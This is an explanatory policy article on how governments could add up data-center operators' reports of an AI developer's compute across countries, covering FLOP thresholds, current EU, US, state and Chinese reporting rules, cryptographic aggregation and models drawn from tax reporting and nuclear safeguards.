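# Cross-border aggregation of AI compute reports

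## Why no single government sees all of a developer's compute

Cross-border aggregation of AI compute reports means adding up what data-center companies in several countries report about one AI company's use of computing power. No government is publicly known to do this yet. If an AI company rents machines from suppliers in four countries, each supplier knows only what it supplied. Without aggregation, a government that collects reports only within its own borders sees only part of the company's total use.

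Here, the *developer* is the company that trains or runs an AI model, together with its parent and subsidiaries. The *operator* runs a data center or sells cloud computing from it. A *compute report* is an operator's statement of how much compute a named customer used, or had available, in a set period. One company can be both developer and operator, as Google and Meta are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls for reporting rules to cover such companies too, so that a developer cannot avoid being reported by calling its own use internal.

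### What a FLOP is, and why laws count it

Compute here means an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. People write these large amounts of compute as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

Training and inference each use a large part of a developer's compute. In a training run, chips process a batch of data, slightly adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), share the adjustment with one another, and repeat this with the next batch. Inference is running the finished model for users.

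An operator can estimate a cluster's FLOP from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without seeing the model or the data. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s does 10^26 FLOP in 29 days if each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. Heim and colleagues argue that operators already have most of the necessary information from billing customers and monitoring hardware, and that they could probably also tell a large training run from inference.

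Lawmakers write limits in FLOP partly because the most capable models need so much compute that a high threshold covers only a small number of companies. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, draws on earlier work to add that compute is easier to observe and measure than data or algorithms, the other main ingredients of an AI model. FLOP is still a crude measure. Models with equal counts can differ in capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same FLOP and a chip that does well at one kind of task can do badly at another. But the alternative is often to take the developer's word, and Heim and colleagues doubt that governments can always rely on that.

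### Where developers' data centers stand

The *home state* is the country where the developer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A *host state* is any country with a data center that the developer uses. Compute reports need to be aggregated across borders mainly because the home and host states are not always the same country.

Chinese developers train some of their models outside China. The Irish Times, in *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), cited anonymous sources who said that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that US export rules keep out of China. In 2026, w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* described a larger case, in which ByteDance would get its chips through an operator named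 Aolani. The Decoder adds that the chips stay in Malaysia and ByteDance uses the computing power there. Most of the hardware was still on order when the story appeared, and Aolani said it was running about $100 million worth. w.media notes that the models could later run inference in China on Chinese-made chips. In that case, operators in neither country would have a record of both the training and the inference.

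There is less evidence that American developers' compute is spread across countries. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from many different companies. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, and lists Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI among Anthropic's suppliers. The sites Epoch AI names have many operators, which already makes the figures hard to add up, but they are all in the United States.

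Developers also have contracts and plans for compute outside the United States. In August 2026, The Business Times' *Anthropic inks US$10 billion computing deal with new cloud startup* cited unnamed people who identified Anthropic as the customer for a 133-megawatt site in Norway. OpenAI's Stargate program includes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. In late October, Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 but that progress was unclear. OpenAI halted its British project in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported that Microsoft rented capacity in Narvik originally meant for OpenAI. A list of announced sites would have credited OpenAI with compute in Britain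 and Norway that it was not using.

The need to get power quickly gives developers a commercial reason to build abroad, though it can also favor building at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, modeled what makes a country attractive for data centers and found that the time it takes to get power matters most. It estimates that a year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life, so a company should be willing to pay double the US price of electricity to start a year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model, so a US developer has good reason to consider Abu Dhabi if its grid connection at home is stalled, and to stay if it isn't.

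*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that over 90% of the leading firms' combined projected AI compute capacity is in North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific, regions that include many governments. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 30 countries with AI chips in the public cloud in October 2023, before much of the current construction. They could not find out how many chips each country had, because cloud companies treat those numbers as highly confidential and none of the ten experts they interviewed would or could give one. Outsiders therefore rely on estimates, such as the chip database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in November 2026, which uses customs and production data. Such estimates can show which country chips are in, but not whose models run on them.

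There is no public evidence that a leading developer has split a single training run, as opposed to its compute as a whole, between two countries. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, but it is not known how many or how far apart they were. Distance makes training less efficient because the chips have to keep exchanging updates. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, needs fewer of these exchanges and may make long distances more practical. Two researchers told Transformer that the worry about split training runs was overstated for now, since only about a dozen companies own large enough data centers. The article suggests that a government could have cloud companies share information to detect a run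 split between them. If those companies answer to different governments, the governments would have to share information too.

### How far one government can reach

A host state can demand records because the data center is on its territory. International law also recognizes jurisdiction by nationality, which lets a state make demands of its own companies wherever they work. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, asked how much this second basis would add to a state's reach. They collected 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States and looked up who operated each. US companies ran 18% of the projects, which made up 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the US share by value was 56%. Chinese companies ran 5% by value.

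The US government's reach is a serious objection to the idea that no government can see the whole. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54% of the world's compute capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the capacity elsewhere would give the US government some legal authority over roughly three quarters of the total. This sum is very rough: the 775 projects include planned ones, the data end in 2024, money is used as a proxy for compute, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Still, Epoch AI reaches a similar figure by a different method, calculating that five US companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

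Even so, missing a quarter or more of the world's compute leaves a large gap, which a developer could use to stay under a limit. A legal claim over a data center also doesn't guarantee access to it. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments can assert overlapping claims to the same data center, and that the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. If the limit is international, other governments will want more than the US government's assurance that its own companies have complied.

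The companies involved in a data centre do not always make it obvious whose compute it holds. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes US sites that the Australian investor Macquarie and Singapore's state fund GIC will own while Anthropic pays rent. *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale* (ITPro) covers an unconfirmed deal in which a London company would supply Anthropic from West Virginia, giving an American developer a British operator on American soil. In the Norwegian contract, a startup leases out the capacity and a Bitcoin miner provides the site. Either might count as the operator, and if both report, the same chips will be counted twice.

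### Four states and one limit

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters in state A and uses data centers in states A, B, C and D. Each operator reports to the state where its data center is located, and the states share no information with one another. Compute is given in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| State | Role | Compute reported |
|---|---|---|
| A | Home state and host state | 42 |
| B | Host state | 31 |
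| C | Host state | 24 |
| D | Host state | 12 |
| Total | | 109 |

The four states have agreed to limit the developer's total for the period to 100 units, or 10^26 FLOP, and the developer has exceeded that limit. State A sees more of the compute than any other state, but it sees only 42 units and has no reason for concern. Sharing figures among only some of the states would not reveal the breach either, because A, B and C together have 97 units and any other three states have fewer. The states can find the breach only by combining all four figures, including D's, which is the smallest.

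The quantities are small by present standards, but the example depends on their proportions. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, running at the speed assumed above, would complete 109 units in under two days.

### Adding figures without showing them

The four states could send each other their figures, but they may not want to, because the figures show how much business each operator does with the developer and something about how much AI capacity each country has. Rival companies and governments would like to know this. Cryptography offers two ways to combine the figures without disclosing them.

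One method is secret sharing. Suppose the operator in B wants to contribute its 31 without telling anyone the number. Its software splits 31 into several random-looking numbers that add up to it, called *shares*, and sends each to a different *custodian*, a government or other body that has agreed to hold them. A single share reveals nothing about the 31, not even its rough size, because the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. The other three operators do the same with their figures. Each custodian adds up the shares it holds, one from every operator, and announces only the result. These results add up to 109, the four operators' total, because adding the shares custodian by custodian gives the same answer as adding them operator by operator.

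The other way uses encryption with a divided key. Some encryption schemes let anyone add two encrypted figures and get their encrypted sum without decrypting either one. All four operators encrypt their figures with the same public key, and a computer adds them. The key that decrypts the total never exists in one place. Each custodian has a *key share*, and a minimum number of custodians, called the *opening threshold*, must use their shares together to decrypt the total. Secret sharing also has an opening threshold. The simple version above requires every custodian, while other versions can work with fewer.

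Both methods aim for what the *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), written for national statistics offices, calls input privacy. This means that whoever does the computing cannot learn or work out what anyone put in. The handbook describes this as especially relevant where the participants distrust one another. However, custodians who reach the opening threshold and agree to cheat can open one operator's figure as easily as the total. The total also reveals some information, since state A can subtract its own 42 from 109 and learn that the other three reported 67 between them.

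Neither method can detect a false input. If the operator in D reports 2 units when it supplied 12, the shares still add up, the key still works, and the total is 99, so the developer appears to be within the limit. Secrecy even makes the lie harder to catch, because nobody can look at D's figure and notice that it is odd. The handbook expressly leaves data integrity out of its scope, including digital signatures, which can prove who sent a figure but not that it is right. To establish that, somebody has to check the operator's records or its machines.

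### What the designer has to decide

Some government or other body must be entitled to receive the total of 109. State A has the most direct power over the developer because the headquarters are there, but B, C and D may doubt that A would act against its own company, and A may object to a foreign recipient that would act against it. The recipient could also be given less than the exact total, for example only whether the developer passed 100.

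C may also have a *data localization* law, which requires certain data to stay in the country or restricts sending it abroad. C's lawyers and courts, not cryptographers, would decide whether the law covers a share that looks meaningless.

Holding the keys gives states power. If the four states hold them and all four must take part in decryption, D can block every result by refusing. If only two are needed, A and B can together read everybody's figures.

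How the states plan to use the total affects all of these choices and determines how accurate the total must be. If they would only ask the developer to explain it, an error of a few units does little harm. But if they would use it to prove that the developer broke an international limit, it must stand up to a challenge. If the operators overstated their figures by 9%, for example, the developer used exactly 100 units and did not break the limit.

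## Who receives compute reports under present law

None of the main AI laws in force in late 2026 requires operators to report how much compute a named developer has used. Governments receive narrower reports, such as a developer's notice about a single model or a supplier's list of the chips it has shipped. They also base their reporting rules on different connections to the country. The European Union requires reports from developers that sell in its market, no matter where they trained their models. China's filing rules are also based on services offered in the country. A 2023 US order, since revoked, relied on the government's authority over companies in the United States, while a new US export rule considers both the origin of the chips and the location of the customer's headquarters. Rules based on the data center's location have produced the least reporting, although the host state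 has the most direct access to the records.

| Law | What brings a company under it | Who receives the information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | European Commission | That a model passed 10^25 FLOP |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Building a very large model or cluster in the United States | Federal government | Training plans, test results, size and place of clusters |
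| California law | Training a model with over 10^26 FLOP | State emergency office | Risk summaries and safety incidents |
| New York law (from January 2027) | Developing or offering such a model in the state | Office in the state's financial regulator | Safety incidents |
| China's filing rules | Offering an AI service to the public in China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment, details of the service |
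| US rule of November 2026: licenses | Using US-controlled chips to serve companies from listed countries | US Commerce Department | What license applicants disclose |
| US rule of November 2026: monthly reports | Supplying such chips to US companies in five countries | US Commerce Department | Chips shipped, with their TPP |

### The EU's notice for large models

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so they can know early that a model will pass the threshold, and the notice can be due before the run is finished. The notice must contain enough information to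 show that the model meets the threshold. The developer can also use it to argue that the model doesn't carry systemic risk despite the compute.

The count is cumulative. Under the Act's recitals, which explain how to read the Act, the total includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by treating each stage as a separate run.

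The duty applies to any developer that offers its model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. A Chinese developer that trains in Malaysia and offers its model in Germany must give the same notice as a French one that trains in France, and must also appoint a representative in the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that ignore their duties.

This is the strongest example in force of a government learning about compute used beyond its borders, but the notice would be a poor substitute for a total. Each notice covers one model, so a developer with ten models just under the threshold sends none. Inference doesn't count, and a model kept for purely internal use will usually fall outside the duty. The developer supplies the figure, and no operator has to confirm it, although the Commission's AI Office can ask for the technical documentation, which must state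 the compute used in training.

The Act binds the Commission to confidentiality. The Commission may share confidential information, including compute figures, with regulators outside the EU only if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them.

### The American duties that lapsed

Unlike the EU's rules, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered hardware as well as models. Companies developing a model with more than 10^26 operations had to keep the federal government informed of their training plans, security measures and safety tests. Companies with a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and power. The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, so a company could use two medium-sized sites together without having to report them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no general federal duty has replaced it.

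The order also led to a proposal that came closer to a compute report than anything now in force. The Commerce Department planned to make American cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report foreign customers who trained large models, a plan the policy researcher Tim Fist analyzed in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that runs export controls.) A cloud company would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the compute involved and the expected start and end dates. Companies reselling American cloud services abroad would have had to report on the same terms.

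Under that plan, the operator would have reported the customer's name and the amount of compute used. But the plan covered only individual training runs by foreign customers, and it remained a proposal. Fist also noted problems that any successor will face. The draft's only technical threshold was a model with "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A foreign AI company may not want its American cloud supplier to record what it trains, since that supplier is often a competitor. And a customer who can afford to train a leading model can also use shell companies to hide its identity.

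### State laws and Chinese filings

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on developers of the largest models. California's law, in force since January 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning toward it along with the original training. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

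California uses a compute threshold to determine which companies must file, but the filings cover other subjects. State officials can infer from a filing that a company has trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, but not how far it exceeded that threshold, where the chips were, or what else the company ran.

China's rules don't even use compute to decide who must file. Its interim measures of 2023 cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The measures exclude companies that develop AI without offering it to the public there. A developer headquartered in Beijing could therefore train a model in Malaysia for customers in Brazil without having to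 file anything under the measures.

### A US rule that follows the chips

The most far-reaching new rule is an export control, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the bureau still takes comments. The rule is aimed at Chinese companies renting chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how that trade grew as the United States tightened its controls on sales to China, with Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand becoming some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

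The rule covers advanced chips subject to US export controls anywhere in the world, including Nvidia's, which a Taiwanese company manufactures. Anyone who exports or re-exports such chips, or transfers them within a country, needs a license if they know, or have reason to know, that the chips are for a data center giving certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 *aggregate TPP*. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

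Total processing performance (TPP) is the export-control measure of a chip's capacity, and aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips that count. It measures how much hardware a customer can use, not how much calculation the customer does, so converting it to FLOP requires further information. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them pass the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that the new rule formally repeals, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 36,000 B200 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia come to about a hundred times the threshold.

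An exception covers computing that serves only a *commercial recommender system*, such as software that ranks products or videos. To use the exception, the supplier must report the arrangement to the bureau. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the exception does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. ByteDance might therefore use the exception to rent chips for ranking TikTok videos, but would lose it if it trained a language model on those chips.

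### Who does the adding

The bureau leaves the aggregation to the companies that supply or hold the chips. In practice, the operator has to do most of it because only the operator knows its customers. The duty applies even to chips the operator bought lawfully years ago. If it starts using them to serve listed-country companies above the threshold, the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that operators will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers.

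They must start by finding out who those customers are. The rule also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains or supplies models for a listed-country company, so an operator may need to know who its customers' customers are. Suppliers have to obtain information about the operator's checks. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier is presumed to know of the forbidden use if the data center can't or won't provide that information. Foreign operators therefore have a strong commercial reason to disclose, even to a seller in another country, because they may otherwise be unable to get more chips.

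The operator then adds up the TPP available to those customers at one site or across *linked data centers*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. An operator with 7 million TPP at each of two linked sites, all serving one Chinese developer, has to count 14 million and needs a license. The firm finds that the rule doesn't settle whether an operator must add together the TPP of separate customers, such as two unrelated Chinese companies that each use 7 million TPP at the same site.

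Under this definition, nobody has to add up the computing power of unlinked sites, whether they belong to one operator or several. A Chinese developer could rent 11 million TPP from each of ten unconnected operators and have access to 110 million TPP while every operator stayed under the threshold. If the developer ran one training job across several of those sites, a regulator could argue that the developer's software had linked them. But the operators might not know that the sites were linked, since each would see only its own part of the job.

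The bureau can also catch some of these arrangements by notifying particular companies that they need a license. In addition, it reads a 2023 rule as covering chips exported on behalf of a listed-country company that will remotely use more than half of a data center's compute. Under that reading, the ten operators would also have to limit the developer to at most half of their capacity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". Even if those claims are correct, they don't make anyone responsible for finding out what the developer rents in all ten places.

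### The 90-day transition

Data centers that were already supplying a "significant volume of compute power" to listed-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that an application still pending on that date isn't enough. Operators that continue without a license may face restrictions on future exports.

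The rule doesn't define a significant volume. A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that anything above 12 million TPP would qualify, but an operator just below that figure can't be sure whether its volume does. WilmerHale adds that the bureau hasn't identified which prohibition these licenses would lift.

If many operators apply, the US government could gain an unusually detailed picture of Chinese developers' compute in other countries. That picture would be skewed, because operators who stop serving Chinese customers do not need to apply and those who intend to evade the rule have a strong incentive not to.

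### Monthly reports from five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. The requirement doesn't apply when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided the bureau receives monthly reports.

Law firms disagree about who must report under the Commerce Department's export rule for advanced AI chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts the duty on the US-headquartered recipients. WilmerHale puts it on the supplier, A&O Shearman on the exporter, and Morrison Foerster on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The official summary at the head of the rule doesn't resolve this, because it makes the exemption depend on "certain reporting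 requirements" without naming who must meet them. The supplier is the more convincing answer, because three firms read the rule that way and the report consists of details that a seller has at hand. Katten's reading can still be right in some cases, since a US company that moves its own chips into Malaysia is both exporter and recipient.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report is due by the first business day of the following month. It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The bureau could use these figures to calculate how much new capacity each American company has put into the five countries.

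These are the only regular reports in this field that a government could add up by company, but they would be a weak basis for estimating a developer's total compute. They record shipments, so they leave out chips that were in the five countries before the rule, and they don't show how heavily anyone used the new ones. If an American cloud company receives the chips and rents them to an American developer, the report may name only the cloud company. The five countries also don't include Norway or the United Arab Emirates, where American developers have large contracts and plans.

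The legal basis of the rule's data-center controls isn't secure either. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations. Congress considered a bill to give the bureau power over remote access but didn't pass it. A court could therefore find that the bureau lacks the authority for part of what it now demands. The firm also sees the announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

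### What host states ask of data centers

Host states could require operators to report their customers' compute directly. To save energy, the EU already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report figures such as energy and water use every year. Regulators can use these figures to locate large sites, but not to tell whose models run there.

Malaysia matters more than most countries because Chinese developers rent compute there. In July 2025 its trade ministry began to require a permit, with 30 days' notice, for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips. The requirement does not cover who uses the chips that stay in the country. There have also been reports of a disclosure duty for Malaysian data centers, but it would be unwise to rely on them without a legal text showing what operators must disclose and to whom.

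The American rule may push host states toward stricter duties. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. A government facing that threat has good reason to learn who rents its data centers. But because the government would be collecting the information to satisfy Washington, China might be less willing to trust it as a neutral source.

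A January 2026 US rule in the Federal Register places a similar duty on Chinese buyers of licensed chips, who must screen remote users to keep out unauthorized ones. Here too, the company holding the chips does the checking, and the US government depends on its records.

### The four states under these rules

In the example of the developer with 109 units of compute (each 10^24 FLOP), operators in all four states reported to their own governments. Present law doesn't guarantee those reports. What anyone learns depends on how the developer used the compute and on which country state A is.

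Suppose first that A is the United States and that the developer put all 109 units into one model, which it sells in Europe. The developer would have to notify the European Commission once it knew that the model would pass 10 units, and the Commission could then request documentation with the full training figure. California would receive risk summaries. If this was the developer's first model above 10^26 FLOP, the fact that California's law now applied would also show that the developer had passed the four states' limit of 100 units. States B, C and D would learn nothing from either source unless they were EU members and the Commission shared the information. If B were Malaysia, the US government would also get monthly lists of new chips going to American companies there.

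Now suppose the developer spent 60 units on inference and divided the other 49 equally among five unrelated models. Each model took 9.8 units, just under the European threshold and far below California's. The developer has used as much compute as before and exceeded the limit by the same amount, but it does not have to notify anyone.

The result changes again if A is China and the operators in B, C and D use American chips. If the 109 units cover 90 days and the chips are H100s at the speed assumed earlier, the developer would need about 158 million TPP in B, 122 million in C and 61 million in D. If each state's capacity were at a single site, all three operators would need US licenses. The United States would then be the best-informed government, though it is neither home nor host. It still wouldn't have the total, because license applications concern capacity and the 42 units used inside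 China would be missing. The developer could also split its 61 million TPP in D among six unlinked data centers, each with about 10 million. None would pass the threshold, and if the developer used no more than half of each, the 2023 rule as the bureau reads it wouldn't cover them either.

### What Washington and Beijing could exchange

These gaps are a reason to doubt that the US and Chinese governments will exchange compute figures soon, because neither yet collects the figures it would have to hand over. The United States receives license applications and shipment reports, mostly designed to monitor Chinese companies and the diversion of chips, but no federal rule requires American developers to report their total compute. China receives filings about services and their content. Before the two governments could exchange developer totals, each would have to ask its companies for them.

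Both governments probably know more about AI compute than they learn through routine legal reporting. Five US companies own most of the world's AI compute, so American officials could learn a great deal from a few requests. Chinese officials can question state-owned telecom companies that run data centers. Intelligence agencies on both sides no doubt make estimates. This information would be hard to exchange, though. A government is unlikely to reveal its intelligence sources to support an estimate, and the other side could do little to check figures that companies provided on request, without a common definition or a duty to keep records.

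Both governments could fix this through domestic law before reaching any international agreement. The 2024 American proposal had the main elements of an operator's report, though it left out domestic customers and inference. China could add a compute figure to its existing filings, but it would also need to require reports on models not offered to the Chinese public. Operators in third countries would remain outside both systems unless their own governments required them to report or, as with the American rule, their supply of chips depended on reporting.

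## Choosing which state or body receives the total

Even if all four states in the example made their operators file compute reports, their agreement would still have to name a *recipient*, the government or international body that may see the total. The recipient doesn't have to calculate the total or hold the keys. The choice matters because a recipient that is the first to learn of a breach can act on it, keep quiet about it or warn the developer.

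The main options are to send the total to the developer's home state alone, to every state that hosts its data centers, to an international body, or to all the states in the agreement. These options differ in whether the recipient can act against the developer, whether it can enter the data centers to check the total, and how much a spy could gain. The hardest case is one in which the recipient is itself the suspected violator. Tax authorities, nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors have run comparable systems for years.

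### The home state alone

As the home state, A can fine the developer, order it to stop a training run and question its executives. It can also enter the data centers that supplied 42 of the 109 units, though it would have to ask B, C and D about the rest.

Giving A the total would reveal little that A couldn't find out anyway. The developer pays for its compute, so it knows roughly how much it has used, and A can order its own company to disclose that amount. For A, the operators' total is mainly a check on the developer's answer. The risk of espionage is also fairly low, because only one government holds the number.

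But this design withholds the total from B, C and D, which have no other good way to learn it. If A's government wants the developer to get ahead of a foreign rival, or ordered the training run itself, A can read the 109 and do nothing, and B can't tell this apart from compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. A home-state rule gives the evidence to the Prover but not to the Verifier.

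Even if the agreement obliges A to announce in every reporting round whether the developer stayed under the limit, the others could check that announcement only if they could see the total themselves. A home-state rule therefore suits a government that wants to regulate its own companies, or allies that trust one another to do so, but it is poorly suited to a cap between rivals.

### Every host state, as in tax reporting

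Tax authorities faced a similar problem. A multinational group earns money in many countries, and a tax authority that sees only the local subsidiary can't judge whether the group has moved its profits elsewhere. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, oversees a standard called *country-by-country reporting* to address this problem.

A multinational group with revenue of at least €750 million prepares one report a year, which gives its revenue, profit and income tax for each country where it does business, according to the OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting*. The parent company files the report with the tax authority where it is resident, which sends it to its counterparts in the other countries. The OECD provides model legislation for the filing and three model agreements for the exchange. The authorities use the reports for high-level risk assessment, which helps them decide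 which companies to examine more closely.

According to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through Country-by-Country Reporting* (2025), over 120 jurisdictions have passed laws requiring country-by-country reports, and there are more than 4,900 bilateral exchange relationships. But 120 jurisdictions can form 7,140 pairs, so many pairs still have no exchange relationship.

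The standard also lets the host state demand the report from the local subsidiary under three conditions, which Tax Research UK's *OECD fails to deliver country by country reporting* (2015) quotes. Either the home state doesn't require the report, the two authorities have a treaty but didn't conclude an exchange agreement under it in time, or the home state agreed to exchange reports and then didn't. A group can avoid filing in many places by naming another of its companies as a surrogate parent, which files in its own country instead. Tax Justice Network (2020), a campaign group, describes the result as a cascade in which the host looks first to the parent's tax authority, then to the surrogate's, and finally to the local subsidiary.

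The group objects that all of this requires an international agreement between the host and the parent's country. The fallback protects a host whose treaty partner fails to meet its obligations, but not a host that has no treaty, which Tax Research UK described as still very common among developing countries. Tax Justice Network (2017) added that a country that demanded the report locally while it waited for an agreement risked a bad review from the OECD. The OECD does have a reason to insist on agreements, because a host outside them hasn't promised to meet the conditions on confidentiality and appropriate use covered in the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024).

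If compute reporting copied this system, the developer would file a statement in A with one line per country (42, 31, 24 and 12), and A would send it to B, C and D. Each host could then compare its own line with what its operators had reported. If all four lines matched, the states could trust the total without relying on A. However, each host would see the others' figures, which the cryptographic methods are meant to prevent.

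Host states have power over the developer. The developer is 9 units over the limit, and even D, the smallest host, supplies 12. Any one host could therefore have kept the developer under the limit by cutting off access to its data centers in time, provided that the developer couldn't move the work elsewhere. Together, the hosts can also enter every site that supplied the compute.

The main objection is that the developer's choice of location decides which governments learn its total. A government could attract one small data center just to find out how much compute a foreign developer uses. The agreement could address this by giving the total only to hosts that supplied a minimum share of it, such as a tenth. D would just qualify, with 11%.

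If A is the suspected violator, it can withhold less information about compute than it could about tax. A tax report comes from the parent company, which already has the whole group's accounts, so a home state that refuses to pass it on cuts off the main source. Compute reports come from operators, so B, C and D already hold three of the four figures. But A can still withhold its own figure of 42 units. The others would then count only 67 units, and the developer would appear to be well within the limit.

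The systems also have different purposes. A tax authority can work with rough, late figures when it is only choosing whom to audit. It seldom has a national-security reason to hide a company's revenue, but a government might well have one to hide a company's compute.

### An international body, as in nuclear safeguards

The agreement could instead send the total to a small international secretariat, which would compare it with the limit and inform the member states. The secretariat would have no developer of its own to protect, and A couldn't suppress the result.

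Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume a similar arrangement, in which cloud companies report large jobs to a central regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names. This is one way to catch developers who split a training run among several cloud companies to stay under a threshold. They consider the main challenge political rather than technical, since the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on the body and its procedures. As a stopgap, they suggest that the companies could share information with each other, although no government would then be sure of learning the result.

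The best-known working example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. A nuclear plant's operator keeps records of the plant's nuclear material and reports to a national authority, which keeps the country's accounts and reports to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors visit the plant and compare the material with the records.

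Most of the European Union has an extra layer of safeguards, run by Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Euratom had these safeguards before its members without nuclear weapons accepted the IAEA's. *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), which the IAEA published, therefore has seven states, Euratom and the IAEA as parties. Its preamble, which Likumi.lv reproduces, describes Euratom's accounts for the Community as a whole, its inspections and its sanctions. The preamble also notes that Euratom has express authority to take on safeguard obligations toward an international organization.

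European nuclear plants report to the European Commission, which EU Monitor describes as the regulator for Euratom safeguards, and the Commission reports to the IAEA. Having a regional body reduces duplicated work, but the IAEA doesn't rely on the Commission's reports alone. It still sends its own inspectors, who work closely with Euratom's teams, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

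A regional intermediary could do the same for compute. If B and C belonged to one, it could add their figures and submit the total, 55. The international body would add A's 42 and D's 12 and get 109 without learning how much B or C had contributed. This would be useful in a region with many small hosts, as long as the other states could check the intermediary's work.

An international secretariat has weak enforcement powers. It can't fine a developer or shut down a data center, and it can enter only the sites its members open to it. In 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea because its measurements didn't match the country's declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency could do little more than refer the case to the UN Security Council. Defenders of an international body can reply that other governments learned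 a great deal from the refusal, and that enforcement would have fallen to those governments anyway.

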